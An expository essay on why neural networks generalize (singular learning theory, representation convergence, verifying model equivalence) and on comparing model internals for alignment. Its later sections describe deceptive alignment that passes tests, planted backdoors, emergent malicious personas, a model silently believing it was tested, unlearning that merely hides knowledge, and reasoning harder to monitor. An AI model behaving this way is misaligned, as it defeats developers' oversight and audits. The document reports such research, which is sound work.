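The Occam bound limits the error of any short function that fits, but it doesn't predict which function training will find. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed over more than two decades, comes closer to such a prediction. It describes an ideal Bayesian learner whose model can compute the same function with many different parameter settings, as neural networks can. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use it to explain how a learner chooses between two solutions:

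1. Start with a prior probability for every parameter setting. It could be the distribution from which training draws its random starting values.
2. After n examples, multiply each setting's probability by e^(−nℓ), where ℓ is its average loss on those examples.
3. Add up the results for all the settings in a small region around a solution. The total, Z, shows how strongly the learner favours that region.
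4. When n is large, the total is approximately given by

$$-\ln Z\approx n\ell+\lambda\ln n$$

The learner favours regions where this quantity is low, which can happen because the loss is low or because λ, the local learning coefficient, is low.

The coefficient λ measures how precisely the parameters have to be set. After n examples, only settings with a loss within roughly 1/n of the minimum keep much of their probability. If the loss rises with the square of the distance in some direction, the width of this range of settings is proportional to 1/√n, and the direction adds 1/2 to λ. If the loss rises with the sixth power, the width shrinks more slowly and the direction adds 1/6. A direction that doesn't change the loss adds nothing. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote the paper by Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, gives a simple example in the 2024 AXRP podcast interview *Singular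 Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. In a model with ten parameters, λ is 5 if the loss rises with the square of the distance in all ten directions, and 4 if it does so in eight and doesn't change in the other two.

Subtracting the formula for one solution from the formula for another gives the odds between them. If u is the solution with the lower λ and v is its competitor,

$$\ln\frac{P(u)}{P(v)}\approx n(\ell_v-\ell_u)+(\lambda_v-\lambda_u)\ln n$$

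If the losses are equal, only the last term remains, and the odds are n raised to the power of the difference in λ. With a difference of 2 and a million examples, the odds are 10¹² to one in favour of the simpler solution.

The simpler solution can even win with a higher loss. Suppose its loss is worse by 0.001 but its λ is lower by 50:

| Examples | Penalty for higher loss (0.001n) | Advantage of lower λ (50 ln n) | Odds |
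|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | e⁴⁷⁶ to one for the simpler |
| 500,000 | 500 | 656 | e¹⁵⁶ to one for the simpler |
| 671,000 | 671 | 671 | About even |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | e³⁰⁹ to one for the more accurate |

The switch is abrupt. At 700,000 examples, only 4% past the break-even point, the odds favour the more accurate solution by more than 500 billion to one.

These figures leave out smaller terms, including one for each region's prior probability. In the equal-loss example, the simpler solution's advantage is 27.6 on the logarithmic scale, so a difference of that size in the omitted terms would cancel it. Murfet says such terms weren't negligible in experiments on small models.

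### A test on small transformers

Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, looked for this trade-off during ordinary training. Each training sequence contained 16 examples of a hidden rule. The rule multiplied eight input numbers by eight fixed weights, summed the results, and added some noise. The network had to predict each output from the examples before it. Each network's hidden rules came from a fixed list of M rules.

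A network can predict from the examples in at least two ways. It can memorize the list of rules and predict from those that match the examples so far, which gives the lowest possible loss for any finite list. Or it can use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that estimates the weights from the examples alone. Ridge regression has a slightly higher loss on the training distribution, but it also works for rules that aren't on the list.

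The researchers trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of different lengths, then tested them on new rules:

- With up to 128 rules, the networks ended up behaving as if they had memorized the list.
- With 362 or more, they ended up close to ridge regression. The networks with 182 and 256 rules finished somewhere in between.
- With 16 to 128 rules, they first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Their loss on new rules fell and then rose again, while they kept getting better at the rules on the list.

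The formula predicts this if training steps take the place of examples. A longer list makes memorizing more complex and reduces its advantage in loss. The estimates of λ mostly agreed with this prediction. For memorizing networks, λ rose with the length of the list and exceeded the value for ridge regression from around the length where the detour began.

Other results fit the theory less well. The estimated λ for memorizing stopped rising at 32 rules, which surprised the researchers. The theory also implies that networks should eventually switch from ridge regression to memorizing for any finite list, but those with the longest lists never did. They may have been too small or needed more training, or gradient descent may differ from Bayesian inference here. This simple form of the trade-off also doesn't explain "grokking", in which networks move from memorizing to a general method. Carroll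 and colleagues caution that a network close to ridge regression on familiar sequences may not follow it on every possible sequence.

### Whether a low λ means a simple function

So far, "simpler" has meant "lower λ", but critics deny that a function with lower λ is necessarily simpler in the ordinary sense. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, argues that λ depends on how a model's parameters map to functions, so one can build a model in which a complicated function has a lower λ than a simple one.

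A model with one parameter, w, is enough to show this:

$$f(x)=(1-w)+w\,x^4+w(w-1)^3$$

At w = 0 the model outputs 1 for every x, and at w = 1 it outputs x⁴. If all the training data are noisy measurements of the value 1 at x = 1, both functions fit equally well. Near w = 0 the loss rises with the square of the distance, so λ is 1/2, but near w = 1 it rises with the sixth power, so λ is 1/6. After a million examples, the Bayesian learner therefore assigns x⁴ roughly 100 times as much probability as the constant function. At x = 2 the constant function outputs 1, while x⁴ outputs 16.

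Skalse's example is a polynomial model with 15 parameters. Murfet replied in the comments that it wasn't obvious which of its solutions had the lower λ, but agreed that suitable examples exist. In Murfet's view, λ measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure how simple a function is in itself. Murfet also agreed that the theory doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular do well on natural data, and that some introductions to it had misled readers.

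Skalse prefers a different explanation of why networks generalize, based on their architecture, which determines how many parameter settings produce each function. Many more settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so randomly chosen parameters are exponentially more likely to give a simple function. Training then works roughly like picking at random among the settings that fit the training data. This agrees with Mingard and colleagues' finding that networks did better than chance on unseen seven-bit inputs when the true function was simple.

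The two sides disagree less than the title of Skalse's essay suggests. Skalse thinks that low λ almost certainly goes with simplicity in real neural networks, but that this is an additional assumption rather than a result of the theory.

### From Bayesian inference to gradient descent

Large networks are trained by gradient descent rather than Bayesian inference. Gradient descent follows a single path from a random starting point, and it could stop at a solution to which Bayesian inference would assign very low probability. In the AXRP interview, Murfet says that no rigorous argument connects the two processes and doesn't expect one soon. The evidence for a connection comes from experiments like the one on ridge regression. Skalse considers the gap unimportant because gradient descent has behaved much like Bayesian sampling in experiments.

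The differences between random seeds suggest that the gap can matter. Qin and colleagues trained transformers to form questions, and the models split between two rules when only the seed changed. That would not have happened if odds like 10¹² to one had governed training. Either the two rules had nearly equal odds in that task, or the outcome depended on the path that training took. The starting point clearly mattered for the image networks that first trained on random labels, though common training techniques nearly removed its effect.

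The theory is also hard to check on large models, because λ has to be estimated. Murfet describes estimates that were accurate for simplified linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, for which mathematicians know the true value. Nobody knows the true value for language models, and Murfet trusts changes in the estimate during training more than its absolute size.

### Evidence that models converge

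If training strongly favours some functions over others, separately trained models should resemble each other. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that different models' representations, the lists of numbers they compute internally for each input, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when one model has seen only pictures and another only text.

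Huh and colleagues gave three reasons to expect this. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best one, and larger models may have a stronger bias towards simple solutions. To test the idea, they took captioned pictures from Wikipedia and found each picture's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model, and its caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. They then calculated the share that the two lists had in common. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this meant strong alignment with some noise or poor alignment.

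Later tests have narrowed the claim. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that some similarity measures give larger models higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Wider layers raise the score by chance, and deeper models have more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. The paper corrected for this by shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions to measure the score expected by chance. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for nearest neighbours.

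Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. The original test used only 1,024 picture-caption pairs, so the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car might be any other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with up to 15 million pairs, and the score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In the larger set, the vision model could find cars in the same pose, while the language model found captions about the same make of car. Scores between models trained on the same kind of data did not drop in this way. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

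*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that the agreement between models isn't limited to close neighbours. For each model, the researchers linked all the items into one network with the shortest possible total length, then compared the links across models. More capable models agreed more on which items were linked, even after correction for chance. But this trend weakened as the researchers required the link lengths to match more closely.

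These studies mostly compare image models with language models, which is a harder test than comparing two language models. They also measure internal similarity on ordinary inputs, so they can't show whether two models respond alike to unusual ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence about outputs, using multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even when the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend with a measure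 that adjusts for accuracy, and suggests that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not add much diversity.

Some of this agreement would appear even among unrelated models, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and some questions may have faulty answer keys. The trend with accuracy still supports the view that better models are becoming more alike, but they also share mistakes, so they aren't always converging on the truth. At 60% agreement, the models still chose different wrong answers in two cases out of five.

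### Whether the simpler function is the intended one

A preference for simple functions makes trained models more predictable, but it only helps if the intended function is simple. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, study cases where it is. They trained an image generator on circles that varied in size, colour and background, using only four of the eight combinations. The generator also produced good pictures of the other four.

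To see why, Ge and colleagues trained small networks to copy three numbers from input to output, again using four of eight combinations. They trained one network normally and others to give wrong outputs on the missing combinations. All of them fitted the four training combinations, but the normally trained network had much smaller weights, which Ge and colleagues use as a measure of simplicity. They also proved that a learner with a suitable penalty on complexity will recover the true function. They showed that its error on new kinds of input shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n if the true function is simpler than every alternative by a fixed margin.

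The proof assumes that the true function is the simplest one that fits. The experiment gives limited support for this, because most of the wrong networks had to learn arbitrary distortions, which are bound to be more complicated than copying. Shortcuts are a harder case because they can be simpler than the true function. When BERT classified one sentence as implying another because they shared the same words, it was using a rule much simpler than English grammar. Huh and colleagues also expect that systems built for a single purpose may use shortcuts that don't reflect reality.

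Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply this worry to AI alignment. The behaviour that developers want may involve many exceptions and fine moral distinctions, while a cruder rule gives the right answer on most training examples. In the example with a difference of 50 in λ, the learner would arrive at the cruder rule until it had seen 671,000 examples, even though the intended rule fit the training data better. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot could make this worse, since compression trades some accuracy for lower complexity.

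A more optimistic view is that people write about right and wrong constantly, so human values may be fairly easy for a model trained on their text to represent. In the ridge regression experiment, the simpler solution was also the one that worked on new problems, and further training made the networks worse at them. In the question-forming task, however, the cruder rule failed. Simplicity for a network can also differ from simplicity for a person. For example, image classifiers have often used texture to identify objects that people recognize by shape.

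## What knowledge of a model's structure adds to comparing outputs

An inductive bias makes some functions that fit the training data more likely than others. Knowing how a model is built can let us rule out functions entirely, sometimes so many that comparing outputs on a few inputs is enough to tell whether two models compute the same function.

### When a few tests are enough

The functions x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) all fit the same three data points. Someone who knows that the true function has degree at most 2 needs only those three points to identify it as f(x) = x, because the other functions all have degree 3.

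Two polynomials of degree d or less that agree at d + 1 points must be the same. Their difference also has degree at most d, so it cannot be zero at more than d points unless it is zero everywhere.

One test can be nearly conclusive if both models are known to be polynomials of degree at most 10. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most ten inputs, so testing them on a random whole number between 1 and a billion reveals the difference with a probability of at least 99.999999%. Without the limit on the degree, one agreement would only rule out a disagreement rate above 95%, at 95% confidence.

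All this requires exact outputs. Two quadratics that agree to within 0.01 at x = 0, 1 and 2 can differ by 1.61 at x = 10. Two polynomials of degree 10 that agree to within 0.01 at every whole number from 0 to 10 can differ by more than a million at x = 20.

#### Machines with a limited number of states

A finite-state machine reads inputs one at a time. Its response depends on the input and on its current internal state, which is one of a finite number. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. In 1956 Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about such a machine by choosing inputs and watching outputs.

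If the machine can have any number of states, no finite set of tests is enough. When the longest test has 1,000 inputs, another machine could copy the first for 1,000 steps, counting as it goes, and then do something else. But counting takes extra states, so a limit on the number of states closes this loophole. If two machines with n states each respond differently to any sequence at all, they do so within 2n − 1 inputs:

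1. Put all 2n states of the two machines into groups, so that states in the same group give the same outputs for the next input, whatever it is. If this produces only one group, the machines never differ.
2. Regroup the states by their outputs over the next two inputs, then three, and so on. As long as longer sequences reveal anything new, each step splits at least one group.
3. There are at least two groups after the first step and there can never be more than 2n, so the splitting ends by step 2n − 1.

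With ten states and two possible inputs, a tester can settle the question by trying all 524,288 sequences of 19 inputs.

A tester who has the design of one machine needs far fewer tests. Vasilevskii in 1973 and Chow in 1978 described methods for this problem, called conformance testing, in which an engineer checks a product against its specification. The tests reach each state in the design, try each input there, and check that the machine has moved to the right state. For a design with ten states and two inputs, 189 tests are enough if the product can be reset and has at most ten states.

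Each extra state that the product might have multiplies the number of tests by roughly the number of possible inputs. For example, a hidden function that switches on after one exact sequence of ten digits, like a combination lock, needs only about ten extra states, but finding it can take ten billion tries. For a language model with 50,000 tokens, one extra state would multiply the tests by about 50,000. A language model that always picks the likeliest token and has a maximum text length is technically a finite-state machine too, but it has as many states as there are texts it can hold, so this limit doesn't help in practice.

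#### Recovering a network from its outputs

Some neural networks also have enough known structure that a finite number of queries can determine the function they compute. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov reported in 2020 that they had recovered a ReLU network with 100,000 parameters, trained to read handwritten digits, from about three million queries. Their copy's output was within about 0.00000003 of the original's on every input. Agreement on three million random inputs would have shown only that the two networks disagreed on fewer than one in a million inputs from the same source.

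The difference comes from the assumptions. The researchers knew the architecture was a plain stack of fully connected ReLU layers, could choose any input, and saw the raw output numbers at high precision. A chatbot that returns sampled words reveals far less per query, and its architecture is much more complicated.

### Proving that two networks agree

Someone who has the weights of both networks can try to prove that they agree. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the general approach for a single network. Formal verification covers every input in a stated region, whereas a test checks only one. The software searches for a counterexample to a property, and if it can show that none exists, the property holds throughout the region. For two networks, a counterexample is an input on which their outputs differ by more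 than some tolerance.

Analysing two networks together can give a tighter limit on how much their outputs differ than analysing each one separately. For example, an original network might compute 2 × ReLU(1.02x) and a compressed copy 2 × ReLU(x), for inputs between −10 and 10. Analysed separately, the original's output lies between 0 and 20.4 and the copy's between 0 and 20, so these ranges alone allow a difference of up to 20.4. A joint analysis tracks the difference through each step. Before the ReLU it is 0.02x, which is at most 0.2 in size. A ReLU can't increase the gap between two numbers, and the final doubling raises the limit to 0.4, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4 over the whole input range.

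The tools ReluDiff and NeuroDiff track differences in this way. According to *SimCert* (2026), NeuroDiff gets tighter limits because it approximates the effect of each ReLU with linear bounds, while ReluDiff falls back on numerical ranges.

The difficulty grows quickly with network size because each ReLU can be on or off, so each added unit doubles the number of possible on-off patterns. Each network in one standard test set, built for aircraft collision avoidance, has only five inputs and 300 hidden units, but those units allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns. Verifiers avoid listing them by bounding many patterns at once and splitting the problem only where the bounds are too loose. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies this strategy to comparing networks. Still, published comparisons of two sets of weights have mostly involved networks with hundreds or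 a few thousand hidden units. To handle larger networks, *SimCert* offers probabilistic guarantees that a compressed network behaves like the original.

For large language models, equivalence checking usually tests whether two implementations of the same model perform the same calculation, which is easier than comparing separately trained models. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) compares implementations of one model in different software frameworks, and a related tool, TrainVerify, checks that training split across many chips performs the intended calculation. Such tools can rewrite one calculation step by step until it matches the other. This catches programming errors, but it can't show that two models with different weights behave alike. An exact check of two separately trained models would nearly always find that they differ, so it would be more useful to measure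 where and by how much.

### The argument for looking inside

Such proofs are out of reach for large language models, so anyone who wants more than output comparisons has to rely on a partial understanding of the internals. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment depends on this understanding. They don't trust test scores alone because, in their account, patterns in the training data shape a model's internal structure, and this structure determines how the model handles new inputs. They compare AI development to industrial chemistry. Developers control the ingredients and can predict the loss, but unlike chemists they don't know exactly what properties the product will have.

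If two models with the same architecture respond differently to the same input, their parameters must differ. Critics can contest whether people can find the differences that matter, and whether safety requires finding them.

The paper discusses both doubts. It answers the view that trial and error will be enough with the history of steam engines. Tinkering produced the early engines, but as engineers pushed them to higher pressures and temperatures, people died in accidents, governments investigated, and safe operation came to require thermodynamics. Useful engines still existed long before the theory, so the analogy supports the paper's argument only if AI systems will have to work far outside the conditions in which developers tried them. The paper presents this as likely for more advanced systems.

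The other doubt is that neural networks may be too complicated to understand, so effort would be better spent on policy and on safeguards around deployed models. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that researchers have found interpretable structure in large language models using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many components, with only a few of them active at once. They add that larger models might even be easier to understand, if such models converge on simpler shared structure. But they concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may well be unattainable.

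#### Testing the developers' understanding

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed making such understanding a formal requirement. He reasoned that if a model hides an ability, developers can fine-tune it on a task that needs that ability. Poor performance then means high loss, so training pushes the model to reveal the ability. But a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims gets the same low loss as one that really shares them, so training doesn't correct the pretense. This is a worse case of the equal-loss problem, because the pretending model may be trying to pass the test.

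Hubinger proposed evaluating the developers as well as the model. They would have to show that they understand what kind of model they got and why training produced it, and the standard would rise with the model's capabilities. Behavioural tests would continue, partly because they might catch an early example of a deceptive model that researchers could then study.

Hubinger acknowledged a large gap in the proposal, which is that nobody knows how to demonstrate this kind of understanding. One candidate, causal scrubbing, replaces the parts of a model's activity that an explanation treats as irrelevant and checks whether the behaviour persists. But an explanation that treats the entire model as relevant passes automatically, because nothing is replaced. Another idea was for developers to remove a behaviour by taking data out of the training set instead of adding corrective data. Taken literally,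 this means retraining the model, which is too expensive for the largest models. Hubinger also considered auditing games, where investigators search for a planted flaw, but found them insufficient on their own.

### Whether the internals define sameness

Glukhov (2026), in *Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, argues that neither outputs nor internals determine when two models count as the same. One differing output is enough to show that two models are not the same, but no number of matching outputs can show that they are. Glukhov calls functional identity "undetermined, not merely difficult to empirically verify".

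That is true of black-box tests of arbitrary functions, but not in general. It relies on the universal approximation theorem, which is roughly that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. A network of known, limited size can't, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues could recover the network they studied. Glukhov also claims that conventional software, unlike learned systems, can in principle be tested completely. Engineers who certify flight software would say this overstates how completely conventional software can be tested.

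Glukhov objects to comparing internals because many sets of parameters compute the same function. Besides the reordering of units, Glukhov mentions rotations of the vectors inside a network and normalization steps that discard overall scale. But identical parameters in the same architecture guarantee the same function, apart from rounding, so comparing parameters can confirm that two models compute the same function in cases where comparing outputs can't.

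Glukhov wants people who compare models to say what they count as the same. For a claim about behaviour, they should state the kinds of input and the tolerance. For a claim about the training process, they should state when two runs count as producing the same system. For a claim about structure, they need a rule that picks one standard version from all the equivalent ones. For the two-unit ReLU network with (w, b, a) = (1, 0, 2) and (−1, 1, 3), such a rule could be to rescale each unit until w is 1 or −1 and then list the units in order of w. Every reordered or rescaled copy then gives the same list. A compressed model may count as the same under a behavioural rule and as different under a structural one. The choice of rule also matters legally, because the European Union's AI Act requires the "identification and traceability" of AI systems but, in Glukhov's view, doesn't make the basis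 for identification clear.

#### An elephant in the hidden layer

Researchers often compare networks by their representations instead of their parameters. A common method calculates how similar a network's internal vectors are for each pair of inputs in a set, then checks whether two networks give the same table of similarities. Reordering a network's units or rotating its internal vectors doesn't change the table. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) showed that this method can still mislead.

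They mainly analysed linear networks with two layers, which multiply the input by one matrix and the result by another. For example, such a network might have to return the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged. If neither matrix changes the vectors, the internal vectors for the two inputs are perpendicular, so the inputs look unrelated. If the first matrix instead keeps (1, 0) the same but turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), and the second matrix reverses this, the network computes the same function, but its internal vectors for the two inputs are now quite similar.

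Braun and colleagues derived equations for all the solutions of such networks and found that most allow almost any internal arrangement. They also altered the weights of a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, which classified handwritten digits, until its internal activity on 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants. Its predicted label stayed the same for every image in the training set. In a stricter test, they changed the table of similarities while preserving the function exactly, for example by adding units that affect nothing downstream.

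Conversely, networks that compute different functions can have similar representations. When the researchers tried to predict one linear network's internal activity from another's, their success depended mainly on which type of solution each network used, and only slightly on whether the two networks computed the same function.

One of their results complicates the argument of Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues. In these linear networks, internal activity on the training inputs gives no information about errors on new data. For instance, if the second number in every training input is zero, the weights on that number don't affect the activity, but they will affect it on an input where that number isn't zero. Comparing activity on tested inputs can thus miss the same differences as comparing outputs, though inspecting the weights could reveal them.

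Representations become more informative if the network has to tolerate noise in its parameters. Take a network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with ab = 1. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to both weights. At an input of 1, the average squared error is

$$0.01\,(a^2+b^2)+0.0001$$

With a = b = 1 this is 0.0201, but with a = 10 and b = 0.1 it is about 1.0, or 50 times as much. Braun and colleagues proved that in their linear networks, all the solutions most robust to such noise have the same table of similarities, which the training data determine. Noise in the inputs doesn't have this effect.

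They suggest that a pressure towards robustness or small weights could explain why separately trained networks, and even brains, often have similar representations. If so, comparing the internals of ordinarily trained networks makes more sense than the elephants imply, but the comparison relies on that pressure. Yang and Park's experiments are encouraging because copying a strong model's internal activity transferred an ability that copying its outputs did not.

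### Comparing the insides of two models

Model diffing means looking for internal differences that explain why two models behave differently. It is easiest when one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, because the copy starts with the same units in the same places, so researchers don't have to match them up.

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated questions. In a 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI compared a model's internal activity before and after such fine-tuning and found several components linked to misaligned characters. One, which they called a "toxic persona", most strongly influenced the malicious behaviour and helped predict which models would show it. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

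Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compare fine-tuned models with their originals one neuron at a time. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, scaled by how active the neuron is, so a change in a neuron can be read as a change in what it contributes. They tested this on models with planted behaviours, including backdoors, which are responses that only a particular trigger sets off. The comparison helped an auditor find the planted behaviours, and some of their methods worked from the weights, which is an advantage over black-box testing because that has to find the trigger first.

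Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. A low score on a test of that knowledge doesn't show by itself whether the facts are gone or something blocks the model from using them. Most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

Models with different architectures have no matching neurons, so researchers train an additional network called a crosscoder. It learns a shared list of features, each with one vector for model A and another for model B. If fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i on text x, the crosscoder approximates the models' internal activity as

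$$h_A(x)\approx\sum_i f_i(x)\,u_i,\qquad h_B(x)\approx\sum_i f_i(x)\,v_i$$

A feature whose vector is close to zero in one model belongs only to the other. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that standard crosscoders tend to find shared features and overlook exclusive ones, which are what someone looking for differences wants. The paper presents a modified version that isolates exclusive features better. But a crosscoder still learns from the models' activity on a sample of text, so it can't learn a difference that nothing in the sample triggers.

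### How far to trust the tools

Internal activity can reveal things about a single model that its outputs don't. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an internal vector in words and another to reconstruct the vector from the description. During an audit of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a form of Hubinger's auditing game, AI agents with this tool investigated a deliberately misaligned model more successfully than agents without it. Training rewards descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, whether or not they are true, so the researchers checked their case studies with other methods.

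These successes fall well short of the understanding that Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want, and two leading teams have turned to narrower goals. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems and measuring progress on them. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. The team had long aimed to explain the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and now concentrates more on work that could improve safety within 18 months. These changes lend some support to the view that full understanding is intractable, at least on the timescale that matters to developers.

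One of Lindsey's reasons is that outputs may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but as of December 2026, the team doesn't consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.
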